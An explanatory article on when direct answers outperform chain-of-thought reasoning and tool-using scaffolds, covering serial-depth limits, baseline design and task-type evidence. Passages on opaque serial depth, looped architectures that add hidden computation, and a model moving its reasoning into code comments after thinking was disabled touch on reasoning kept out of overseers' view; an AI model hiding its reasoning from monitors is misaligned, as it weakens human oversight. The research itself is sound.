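# When direct answers beat chain-of-thought reasoning and tool-using scaffolds

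## What direct answers, chains of thought and scaffolds are

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, called a token. It can answer a question directly, or it can first write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. It can also work inside a scaffold, a larger program that lets it search the web, run code or pass parts of the job to other models. Chains of thought and scaffolds are behind much of the progress of language models since 2022, especially in mathematics and programming. But they take extra time and tokens on every question, including those the model could have answered correctly in one word, and on some questions they lead the model to a wrong answer when its direct answer would have been right.

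### Tokens and the forward pass

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers, and a transformer needs one forward pass to produce one token. In that pass it turns the text so far into lists of numbers and sends them up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position in the text draws on earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each position separately. The top of the stack yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, appends it to the text and starts the stack again from the bottom. If f stands for one pass together with the choice of a token, then

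xₙ₊₁ = f(x₁, …, xₙ), and xₙ₊₂ = f(x₁, …, xₙ, xₙ₊₁),

and so on until the reply is complete.

Within this process, information moves only upward through the layers. A result that emerges in layer 40 can return to layer 3 only if the model writes it down as a token, which the next pass reads in at the bottom. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives an upper bound on how many elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, a model can perform in sequence before it has to produce a token. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations to this bound, so a longer prompt gives the model much more to process in parallel but hardly increases the number of steps it can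 take in sequence.

Each token a model writes lets it run that sequence again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth, allowed T intermediate tokens, can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can compute. They also trained small transformers on four synthetic tasks. A shallow model could do modular addition, which splits easily into parallel parts, without written steps. The other three tasks were serial. One was composing permutations, which is like following the order of a few cards through a long series of shuffles. On these tasks, models without written steps needed great depth or failed, while models with them succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

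The number of steps in a chain of thought also affects what a transformer can compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a chain adds very little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the chain is as long as the input, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine. Under standard conjectures, a transformer that answers immediately cannot do this.

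These are theorems about what some setting of the weights could achieve as problems grow without limit. They don't establish whether a trained model uses its steps well, and they have little bearing on short questions that a model can answer in one pass. Extra passes also add no facts to the weights.

The content of the tokens also matters. In experiments on two synthetic tasks with one small model, *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that written tokens store intermediate values much as variables do in a program. Filler text, such as a row of dots, gives the model extra positions to compute on but carries no result back to the first layer. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), filler can match a chain of thought on certain tasks, but it cannot take a transformer beyond the class of problems that shallow circuits solve in parallel. A stored value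 helps only if it is right, because later passes use a mistaken remainder as readily as a correct one.

### Direct answers and reasoning models

A direct answer is an answer with no written reasoning before it. *To CoT or not to CoT* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a response that contains only the answer, and a chain of thought as a longer sequence from which a program or reader has to extract the answer. The paper's direct-answer prompts told the model to generate the answer immediately. A model may ignore such an instruction, so a requested direct answer is weaker evidence than a forced one, where the experimenter prevents or excludes any earlier reasoning text.

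Early chains of thought came from prompting alone. A reasoning model has been trained to write long reasoning before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end well and so makes the habits behind them more common. Much of this reasoning is hidden from users. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a response can involve from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which the company hides but bills as output. A user who sees a one-word reply therefore cannot tell from the reply alone whether it was a direct answer.

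Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much a reasoning model writes before answering. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", with the available levels depending on the model. The control is loose, since the same level produces fewer tokens on a simple task than on a complex one. Several of the strongest models no longer let users turn reasoning off. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set effort to "none", and *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, lists Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 among the models with this restriction. These Claude models may still skip reasoning when a request is simple, but users no longer control when that happens.

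### Tool calls and scaffolds

A language model produces only text, so it cannot look anything up or run a program by itself. A tool call is text in an agreed format that names a tool and gives its inputs. Software outside the model recognizes the format, runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the model then continues. In Anthropic's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model calls a weather function, receives "20°C, sunny", and reports the result in a sentence. The model can reason before and between calls, so chains of thought and tool use often occur together.

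A scaffold is the program around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory, planning steps or other agents. ReAct is a very simple one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes it in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) as a loop in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe, another METR scaffold, adds an advisor subagent before every action. A subagent is another run of a model with its own instructions, so each one adds delay and more chances of error.

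Many writers use "harness" for the same thing. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the part that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop, and "scaffold" for the instructions and tools the model works from. It notes that common usage is looser. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness, whose functions include managing what enters the model's context, storing the state of the work and checking results. An experiment that compares "a model" with "an agent" may therefore change half a dozen things at once.

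### Two questions, answered three ways

Take one question that asks for an obscure fact and one that needs several steps of arithmetic. The arithmetic comes from Anthropic's documentation.

| | Where was the botanist Erik Acharius born? | What is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Gävle. | 21. |
| Chain of thought | Acharius was a Swedish botanist who studied lichens. He was a pupil of Linnaeus at Uppsala. He was born in Gävle. | 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147. Then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21. Then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0. The answer is 21. |
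| Tool call | The model sends a search engine the query "Erik Acharius birthplace", receives a short biography and copies the town from it. | The model sends a code interpreter the expression gcd(1071, 462), receives 21 and repeats it. |

Each line of the arithmetic uses the remainder from the line before. To answer directly, the model has to compute the whole series in one forward pass, find a shortcut, or have seen the pair of numbers in training. If it writes the remainders down, it can work through the series one line at a time.

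The sentences about Acharius look similar, but the model can't work out his birthplace from them, because nothing about lichens or Uppsala implies Gävle. The birthplace is parametric knowledge, a fact that is either stored in the model's weights or missing from them. The extra sentences might help the model retrieve it, but they might equally lead it toward Uppsala. If the fact is missing, a longer chain can only end in a guess or an admission of ignorance, whereas a search can supply the town. If the fact is present and the model would have given it correctly, the search is tool overuse, which means calling a tool for a question that didn't need one.

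### From "think step by step" to agents

Chain-of-thought reasoning began as a way of writing prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples, with their intermediate steps, before each new problem. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and reached 9. The method raised accuracy from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, highlights this result. A few months later, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) got large gains without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer.

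OpenAI moved chain-of-thought reasoning from the prompt into training with o1, which it previewed in September 2024 and released in full that December. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. They found that reasoning models grew from a negligible share of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. Their share of requests may well have been lower, since these models write more per request. Over the same months, programming grew from about 11% of tokens to over 50%, and tool calls also rose. Earlier OpenAI reasoning models had defaulted to medium effort, but GPT-5.1 performed no reasoning unless the user asked for it, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*. By late 2026, Anthropic's models from Claude 5 onward reason by default, as does the Gemini 3 family, according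 to Google Cloud. Developers also increasingly train models to plan, call tools and recover from errors as agents.

### Three claims that are often run together

Complaints about too much structure can mean different things. Let A(s) be the share of questions a system gets right with structure s, where s = 0 is a direct answer, and let C(s) be the time or tokens it uses.

- Structure adds delay without gain: C(s) > C(0), while A(s) is about equal to A(0).
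- Structure lowers accuracy: A(s) < A(0).
- More structure is worse than some: A(t) < A(s), where t > s > 0.

Suppose accuracy is 70% with direct answers, 85% with short chains of thought and 80% with long ones. Lengthening the chains then lowers accuracy, but direct answers are still the least accurate option.

The claim about delay is the mildest and has broad support. Sprague and colleagues pooled comparisons from 110 papers and found that written steps help most in mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks. On other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. They did not count this difference as an improvement from written reasoning, because a fair test would have given the direct answers an equal amount of computation. Scaffolds can also differ widely in token use with little difference in accuracy. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev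 ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times, while each model's pass rates stayed within 8 percentage points. Eight points is only four of the 50 tasks, so the study is much stronger evidence for a difference in token use than for equal quality.

Whether structure lowers accuracy can depend on the model. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested how well commercial models read the orientation of symbols on eye-test charts. Switching GPT from its fast mode to its thinking mode cut accuracy from 97.0% to 93.3% and lengthened the median trial from 70 to 104 seconds. The same switch raised the accuracy of Grok, xAI's model, from 64.1% to 96.6% and lengthened its median trial from 8 to 85 seconds. The times include the testers' own handling, and a model may still write some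 reasoning in fast mode, but the opposite results on the same task are a reason not to conclude that reasoning helps or hurts in general.

Averages can also hide losses. The change in accuracy equals the share of answers that structure corrects minus the share it makes wrong. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right directly, and written steps correct five answers but make five others wrong, its score stays at 80. Those five new mistakes are structure-induced errors, meaning answers the model would have got right without the added steps, tools or agents. If those five questions could be identified beforehand, answering them directly and using written steps for the rest would raise the score to 85.

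Testing whether more structure is worse than some requires comparing at least two levels above zero, not just "on" with "off". Such comparisons often favor the higher level. *Exstill* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose from 67.1% to 76.3% across eight reasoning benchmarks when its effort setting went from 25 to 100, using about 2.5 times as many tokens. In other cases, the added structure makes no clear difference. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the specialized coding scaffolds that the models' developers had built. Neither scaffold outperformed METR's default ones on the length of task the models could complete. Every run used a scaffold, so the comparison cannot show how either model would have done without one.

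## What counts as a direct answer in an experiment

It is also hard to establish a baseline with no written reasoning. The gain from a chain of thought is its accuracy minus the accuracy of direct answers, so any reasoning in the direct answers makes the gain look smaller. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that only four constrained the direct answer. The other 16 asked for the final answer, showed answer-only examples, or just posed the question, without limiting how much the model could write.

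### Requested and forced baselines

To measure how much this matters, Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with up to 35 billion parameters. They repeated the experiment on six larger models, the largest with 675 billion parameters, and on Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode off. The questions came from GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. The researchers saved a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, to check their findings at the end. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

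Each model answered every question in three ways, under 24 randomly drawn prompt templates. One prompt asked it to think step by step. Another, the requested baseline, asked for only the final answer. For the forced baseline, the researchers started the model's reply with the opening of the answer box and let the model add at most 16 tokens, or 64 on HotpotQA, where some answers are long names.

One MATH-500 question asks what number to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. A Qwen model was told to give only the answer, but it used 84 tokens, explaining the rule for dividing by a fraction before correctly answering 3/2. When the researchers wrote the start of its reply, the same model incorrectly answered 10 × 3/2.

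The share of requested direct answers that ran past 16 tokens, which the paper calls w, averaged 43% on both mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K it ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Some of the long answers contained no reasoning and only restated the question. In a sample classified by a language model, 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500 contained a real step toward the solution, compared with at most 1% of the short ones.

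The long answers scored similarly to chains of thought. On MATH-500, they were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for chains of thought and 17.7% for forced answers on the same questions. Qwen4-Max wrote long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions, even with its reasoning mode off. A chain of thought raised its score by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and 16.0 points over the forced one.

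If long requested answers score like chains of thought, and short ones like forced answers, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers.

For Qwen4-Max, the formula gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. It worked well on MATH-500, less well on GSM8K, and failed on HotpotQA, where long answers are often just long names.

### Findings that changed with the baseline

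Models differ so much in how often they reason unasked that the choice of baseline also changes which models seem to benefit most. For every pair of models, Ariel and colleagues checked which one gained more under each baseline. They also fitted a line across models to see whether the gain rises with a model's direct accuracy.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested answers longer than 16 tokens | 43% | 43% | 32% |
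| Pairs of models that changed order | 20% | 21% | 18% |
| Slope of gain on accuracy, requested baseline | −0.320 | 0.033 | 0.325 |
| Slope of gain on accuracy, forced baseline | 0.343 | 1.066 | 0.823 |

Even pairs with clearly different gains sometimes changed order. On MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains were more than 5 points apart under both baselines did so. Changing the prompt template had a much smaller effect, since any two templates under the same baseline ordered 92–96% of pairs the same way. Reversals were about as common among the larger models, occurring in 9 of 45 comparisons.

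On GSM8K, the slope is negative with requested answers, which suggests that reasoning helps weaker models more, and positive with forced answers, which suggests the opposite. Both 95% intervals include zero, so neither slope is reliable by itself. The difference between them is much better supported, at −0.663 with an interval from −1.160 to −0.347. When the researchers replaced direct accuracy with an outside index of general capability, both GSM8K slopes were positive, but their intervals still included zero. The study is therefore good evidence that requested answers hide part of what stronger models gain from reasoning, but weak evidence about which models gain most in grade-school arithmetic.

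Five-shot prompting, which places five solved questions before the real one, also seemed to help or hurt depending on the baseline. On GSM8K, examples that contained answers but no working lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points when the model was free to write and raised it by 2.87 points when its answer was forced. The likely reason is that the examples taught models to answer briefly. They cut the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%, so models that were free to write lost the benefit of reasoning they had been doing unasked, a benefit that forced answers never had. The two measurements ordered 181 of 406 pairs of models differently.

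Whether a chain of thought appears to help or hurt can depend on the baseline. On HotpotQA, the average gain was 0.9 points over requested answers and −1.3 over forced ones. This is poor evidence that reasoning does harm, because both figures are small and the median model still gained slightly over its forced answers. But many reports that reasoning "slightly hurts" rely on differences of about this size.

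Whether models answer directly on request also depends on the prompt's wording. With no instruction about working, models wrote at length on every GSM8K question. When the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", they still wrote at length on a third of the questions. Accuracy on forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across all six wordings the researchers tried.

Despite that stability, the forced baseline isn't right for every purpose. A company that will simply ask its models for short answers needs to know what those requests produce, including any reasoning. Ariel and colleagues simulated a team that could use chains of thought for only a third of its models. When the team used requested answers in practice, choosing that third by gains over forced answers lost 13.08 more points per chosen model on MATH-500 than choosing by gains over requested answers.

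### Reasoning in tool calls, filler text and loops

Turning off a model's reasoning setting may only move the reasoning elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.5 lost very little accuracy on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, when testers disabled its thinking. It used its Python tool to take notes, repeatedly writing long comments in code that printed something trivial. These comments are a chain of thought, even though they would not be counted as reasoning tokens.

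OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, with reasoning prevented, could do many more tasks than earlier models, including tasks where it could not move its reasoning into tool calls or the final output. Testing the model on such a task, for example a question that requires a number immediately, is much closer to forcing a direct answer than switching thinking off and leaving tools on.

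Filler text is harder to classify. An experimenter might place the numbers from 1 to 300, a row of dots or some dummy Latin between the question and the answer. None of this is reasoning, so an answer that follows it is still a direct answer. But some recent models use the extra positions, and Opus 4.5 improved by about six points on easy competition problems with any of the three. Changing the prompt's explanation of the filler's purpose made almost no difference, which suggests that the extra positions caused the improvement. Repeating the question several times produced a similar improvement. Direct answers with filler need their own label in a results table because they use more computation than plain direct answers.

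Recurrent depth adds computation without adding text. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends the intermediate result through some of its layers several times before it produces the next token. According to Kahn (2026), in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms*, OpenAI used this method for part of GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's statements are less definite. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that Astra uses recurrent depth, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. He also said that the computational depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he attributes the models' greater ability without written reasoning to better pretraining and does not mention loops. Astra's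 design therefore remains uncertain, and its strong direct answers do not prove that it uses recurrent depth.

Despite this uncertainty, an answer from a looped model counts as a direct answer if no reasoning text comes before it. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would have the same effect. Looping does change how much sequential work a model can do before giving a direct answer. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure this, building on the bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for Gemma 3.

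Loops could also change what a model can do with filler tokens. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* relays a report that OpenAI's approach resembles a looped design published in 2025. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (Baert, 2026) describes a memory-saving option in that design. If the model loops ten times per token but has storage for only five loops, the result of the sixth loop overwrites that of the first. The next token's first loop then reads a result that has already been through six loops. Sequential work could therefore build up from token to token, even if the tokens were only dots. OpenAI has not disclosed whether Astra stores its results this way.

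Baert also tested Astra on long chains of small calculations. The prompt asked for a single number, and a check confirmed that every response used zero reasoning tokens. Astra could handle chains about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model. Baert later found that Astra could guess some results using statistical shortcuts. On new versions of the task designed to block these shortcuts, the ratio fell to about three. Each line of the original prompt also ended in an unfilled note such as "b is now ...", and these notes may have served as filler.

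### Other differences between the conditions

Even when an experiment excludes all reasoning from its direct answers, it can make reasoning look much more useful than it is if the grader rejects correct answers because of their format. In the study by Ariel and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the larger models, usually answered direct requests with a bare number instead of putting it in the box the prompt asked for. Its direct answers scored 11.4% on GSM8K under a strict grader and 40.2% under one that accepted correct answers in any format. The same change in grading reduced the model's apparent gain from a chain of thought on HotpotQA from 42.8 points to 2.9.

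A model trained to reason before nearly every answer has had little practice at answering immediately, so if it does badly when forced to, part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar situation. Forcing a direct answer by beginning the model's reply can also help for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote any working when asked for an answer, yet its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the researchers began its reply. Examples that contain only answers can make the forced format more familiar, but they may also change how the model approaches the task.

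Some direct answers come from memory. On older public competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 80–90% without written reasoning, and its success was unrelated to their difficulty. It had probably seen many of the answers in training. Old benchmarks can therefore overstate how well direct answering would work on new questions.

Unequal computation usually favors reasoning, because each token a model writes adds a forward pass. Comparisons between one model and a team of agents have the same imbalance. But a limit on output length can put reasoning at a disadvantage. Ariel and colleagues ran eight models with their built-in reasoning modes on and counted any unfinished output as wrong. With a limit of 30,720 tokens, these models averaged 85.5% on MATH-500, compared with 53.3% when direct answers were requested. Lowering only the limit, to 3,072 tokens, reduced the reasoning average to 51.7%, slightly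 below the direct-answer average.

### Isolating the effect of written reasoning

Ariel and colleagues note that neither of their baselines isolates the effect of reasoning, since starting a reply and cutting it short can change an answer in other ways. A better comparison would add a third condition, in which the model gives a forced direct answer after filler text as long as its own chain of thought. Let D be accuracy with a plain forced answer, F accuracy with the filler, and R accuracy with the chain of thought. Then

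R − D = (F − D) + (R − F).

The first bracket is the value of the extra tokens alone, and the second is the value of what the model wrote in them, including the chance to store a result and read it back. Filler is unfamiliar to most models, so F may be too low and the second bracket too large. A chain of thought written for a different question would be a useful further control because it looks like normal reasoning but contains nothing relevant.

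All conditions should use the same new questions and the same set of prompt templates. The grader should accept a correct answer in any format, and the length limit should be high enough that few chains of thought are cut off.

Some commercial models no longer let users turn reasoning off. If an experimenter also cannot write the start of the model's reply, the only option is to request direct answers and discard those that contain reasoning. This biases the remaining sample toward easier questions, because models reason unasked more often on harder ones. The experimenter must therefore compute the chain-of-thought score on the same remaining questions, and the result applies only to questions of that kind.

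## Which kinds of task gain from written steps

Written reasoning raises accuracy far more on some tasks than on others. In the best-known account of the difference, Sprague and colleagues concluded that it helps mainly on symbolic tasks, which have a natural and widely accepted formal system for solving them. Multiplying 12 by 4 is symbolic because arithmetic gives the answer. One of their non-symbolic examples is the question of where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Someone could translate that question into formal logic, but there is no agreed way to do it.

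The argument for a general rule has four premises:

1. Some questions need a long series of steps, each using the result of the one before.
2. A model can carry out only a limited number of such steps in one forward pass, and it can do more if it writes down the results as it goes.
3. The questions that need such a series are mostly symbolic.
4. What holds for models prompted to reason also holds for models trained to reason.

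If all four claims are true, a developer could turn reasoning on for mathematics and logic, turn it off for nearly everything else, and lose very little accuracy. The first two have good support. The third is only roughly true, and the evidence on the fourth is mixed.

### The evidence from 2024

Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons of chains of thought with direct answers from 110 papers, which they drew from the 4,642 at three 2024 conferences. On average, written steps added 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks (such as sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average gain was only 0.7 points. Some of the largest gains outside these three categories also involved symbolic work. A navigation task in BIG-Bench Hard, for example, looks like spatial reasoning but depends on counting steps.

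The researchers then ran 14 models on 20 datasets of their own choosing.

| Category | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" covers questions in ordinary language that take more than a simple inference, such as working out the culprit in a murder mystery.

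In these experiments, models that received the direct prompt nearly always answered within the first 60 characters, which left little room for the unrequested reasoning that Ariel and colleagues found elsewhere. The survey doesn't show whether this was also true in the 110 papers. Unrequested reasoning in those papers' direct answers may partly explain why the average gain in mathematics was 12.3 points in the literature but 27.6 in the new experiments, although the models and datasets also differed.

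Written steps helped less outside mathematics and symbolic tasks, but the benefit was still statistically significant in 59 of 182 combinations of model and dataset. Nearly half of those 59 involved MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, or its harder successor, MMLU Pro.

### The equals sign in MMLU

Sprague and colleagues looked for a feature that would distinguish the MMLU questions that gained from written steps. The best one was whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's chain of thought. They reported that questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain.

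The 95% figure is near the top of the range across the 14 models. The share ran from 10% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62%. On MMLU Pro the median was 89%. Later papers sometimes cite the 95% without the "as much as"; *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) is one example.

Written reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU by 4.2 points. Questions with an equals sign were only 10.3% of the total but contributed 2.4 of those points, so accuracy on them rose by about 23 points. The remaining questions contributed 1.8 points, and accuracy on them rose by about 2 points. The benefit was concentrated in questions with an equals sign, but turning reasoning off for the others would still have lowered GPT-4o's accuracy slightly.

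A developer also can't use this test to decide when to turn reasoning on, because it checks for an equals sign in the chain of thought, which exists only after the model has reasoned.

### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues also investigated which part of a chain of thought produces the gain. They divided problem-solving into planning, which turns the question into a formal specification, and execution, which carries it out. In one of their problems, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40.

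The models wrote their plans as Python programs for mathematics and as logical formulas for logic problems. They then answered straight from the plan, worked through it in writing, or handed it to a symbolic solver. The solver was a Python interpreter for mathematics and Z3, an automated theorem prover, for logic. Llama 3.1 70B scored as follows:

| | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
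| Direct answer | 39.1% | 12.8% | 50.0% | 69.5% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2% | 15.8% | 53.5% | 72.9% |
| Chain of thought | 96.1% | 47.8% | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| Plan, then written steps | 94.7% | 49.7% | 65.5% | 73.9% |
| Plan, then solver | 94.4% | 68.0% | 91.7% | 70.0% |

GSM8K-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with larger numbers. FOLIO and ContextHub test logical reasoning, and the ContextHub column shows its simpler deduction problems.

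On both sets of math problems, a plan alone added only 3 points, while written execution added more than 30. A plan also puts much relevant text before the answer but lacks the intermediate results, so extra tokens by themselves probably explain little of the gain.

The solver did best where the steps were hard to carry out accurately. Language models can easily make mistakes multiplying large numbers, which a Python interpreter does reliably. The arithmetic in ordinary GSM8K problems is much easier, and three of the four models did slightly better on them with a chain of thought than with the solver.

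A solver also needs a valid plan. On FOLIO, 16.7% of Llama 3.1 70B's plans failed to run, and so did 46.8% of the plans from the much smaller Mistral 7B. The researchers replaced each failure with a random guess. With a chain of thought, a model can work through a loosely worded plan that a theorem prover would reject.

The split between planning and execution is less clear in logic than in arithmetic. On the ContextHub problems, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.0% with direct answers to 55.8% with a plan alone, and to 73.0% with a chain of thought. Planning brought most of the improvement. But the problems have three possible answers, so 23.0% is worse than guessing. Something besides the lack of written execution probably lowered the direct-answer score.

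### Why one forward pass can run out of steps

The serial-computation argument explains why execution benefits so much from written steps. When the model writes down a result, the next forward pass can start from it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that nearly all known results limit transformers that answer immediately to problems in the complexity class TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, even as the input grows. Deciding whether two points in a network are connected, an example from *Let Me Think!* (2025), probably lies outside TC⁰. With written steps, a model could follow the links one at a time.

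Such theorems don't predict where a real model will fail. Kurtulush examined one that guarantees failure at certain serial tasks once the prompt is long enough. For the three models in the study, the guarantee applies only to prompts whose length in tokens is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. Benchmark prompts have a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

Kurtulush therefore tested the idea directly, by sorting problems according to the number of steps they need. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 32B on GSM8K:

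| Calculation steps | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| Chain of thought | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| Number of problems | 48 | 444 | 294 | 14 |

The direct answers could be at most 32 tokens long, so the model had little room to reason in them. The last column covers only 14 problems, but the competition problems in MATH show the same pattern. Direct accuracy there fell from 45.5% on the shortest problems to 15.4% on the longest, while chain-of-thought accuracy fell much less, from 88.3% to 82.7%.

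Any added difficulty in understanding longer problems doesn't explain the pattern, because it should have lowered accuracy with a chain of thought just as much. Memorized answers don't explain it either. When Kurtulush used versions of the GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, the three models still gained between 60 and 65 points from written steps. But the experiment can't separate the value of storing results from that of extra computation.

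Before collecting most of the data, Kurtulush also predicted that written steps would lower accuracy on questions that need little serial work. The prediction failed on both MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Across three models, the effect of a chain of thought ranged from nothing to a gain of 4.6 points, so the extra steps were mostly unnecessary but did no measurable harm. Direct accuracy on ARC-Challenge was already between 82% and 95%, which left little room for a gain. The models may have seen the questions in training, which could partly explain the high accuracy.

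*When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) offers another explanation, based on what a model can learn from examples in its prompt. An example that gives only the final answer shows the combined effect of all the steps. If an example shows T steps that all apply the same rule, it demonstrates that rule T times, so the model needs roughly 1/T as many examples. This saving disappears if each step uses a different rule.

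Written steps also help when the individual steps are uncertain. Suppose each step has two possible outcomes and the likelier one occurs 80% of the time, a lead of 60 percentage points. After three steps, the lead shrinks to 0.6³, or 21.6 points. The number of examples needed to identify the likelier outcome grows with the inverse square of the lead. A learner that sees only the endpoints therefore needs almost eight times as many examples as one that sees a single step, even before counting the benefit of a repeated rule.

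Wang and colleagues tested their account on synthetic tasks and modular addition, so it is less well supported than the limit on serial steps. The two explanations are compatible but lead to different predictions. If only the number of steps matters, writing out the steps should help about equally with ten additions and ten unrelated inferences. According to Wang and colleagues, it should help more with the additions.

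### Tasks that do not fit the categories

Some symbolic tasks gain nothing from written steps because the model can already do them directly. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome. On four tasks that Gemma4-31B could already do almost perfectly, turning on its thinking mode made practically no difference. Turning on thinking mode lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on palindromes. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) similarly reports that thinking brought no advantage on the simplest logic puzzles, but a growing advantage on those of medium complexity.

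Other tasks gain nothing from written steps because they are too hard for the model to get the steps right. Sprague and colleagues classified GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, as mathematical. GPT-4o scored 25.9% on it with direct answers and 23.7% with a chain of thought, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The largest gains should therefore come on tasks that need too many steps for one forward pass but whose individual steps the model can do. These tasks change as models improve. In Kurtulush's study, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 23.1% on GSM8K when answering directly, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 39.9%. A list of task types based on 2024 models can't show which tasks would gain most for a much stronger model.

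Gains also vary widely within categories. The soft-reasoning average of +2.0 in 2024 included MuSR, a set of questions about long stories. A chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.8% to 87.6% on MuSR's murder mysteries and from 45.3% to 67.6% on questions about where characters think an object is. On questions about assigning people to teams, it barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy and lowered Qwen 2 72B's by 8.8 points. Sprague and colleagues call MuSR "semi-symbolic" because a murder mystery has a logical core (motive, means and opportunity) that the reader must use common sense to extract.

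Written steps can also help a model judge other models' answers, even when no formal system determines which answer is better. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judgments made with and without thinking. On reasoning questions, the thinking mode alone was right in 16.58% of cases, and the non-thinking mode alone in 1.72%. Some of these questions may have involved calculation, but judgments on difficult chat comparisons also improved considerably. In ordinary chat, both modes were right 93.43% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

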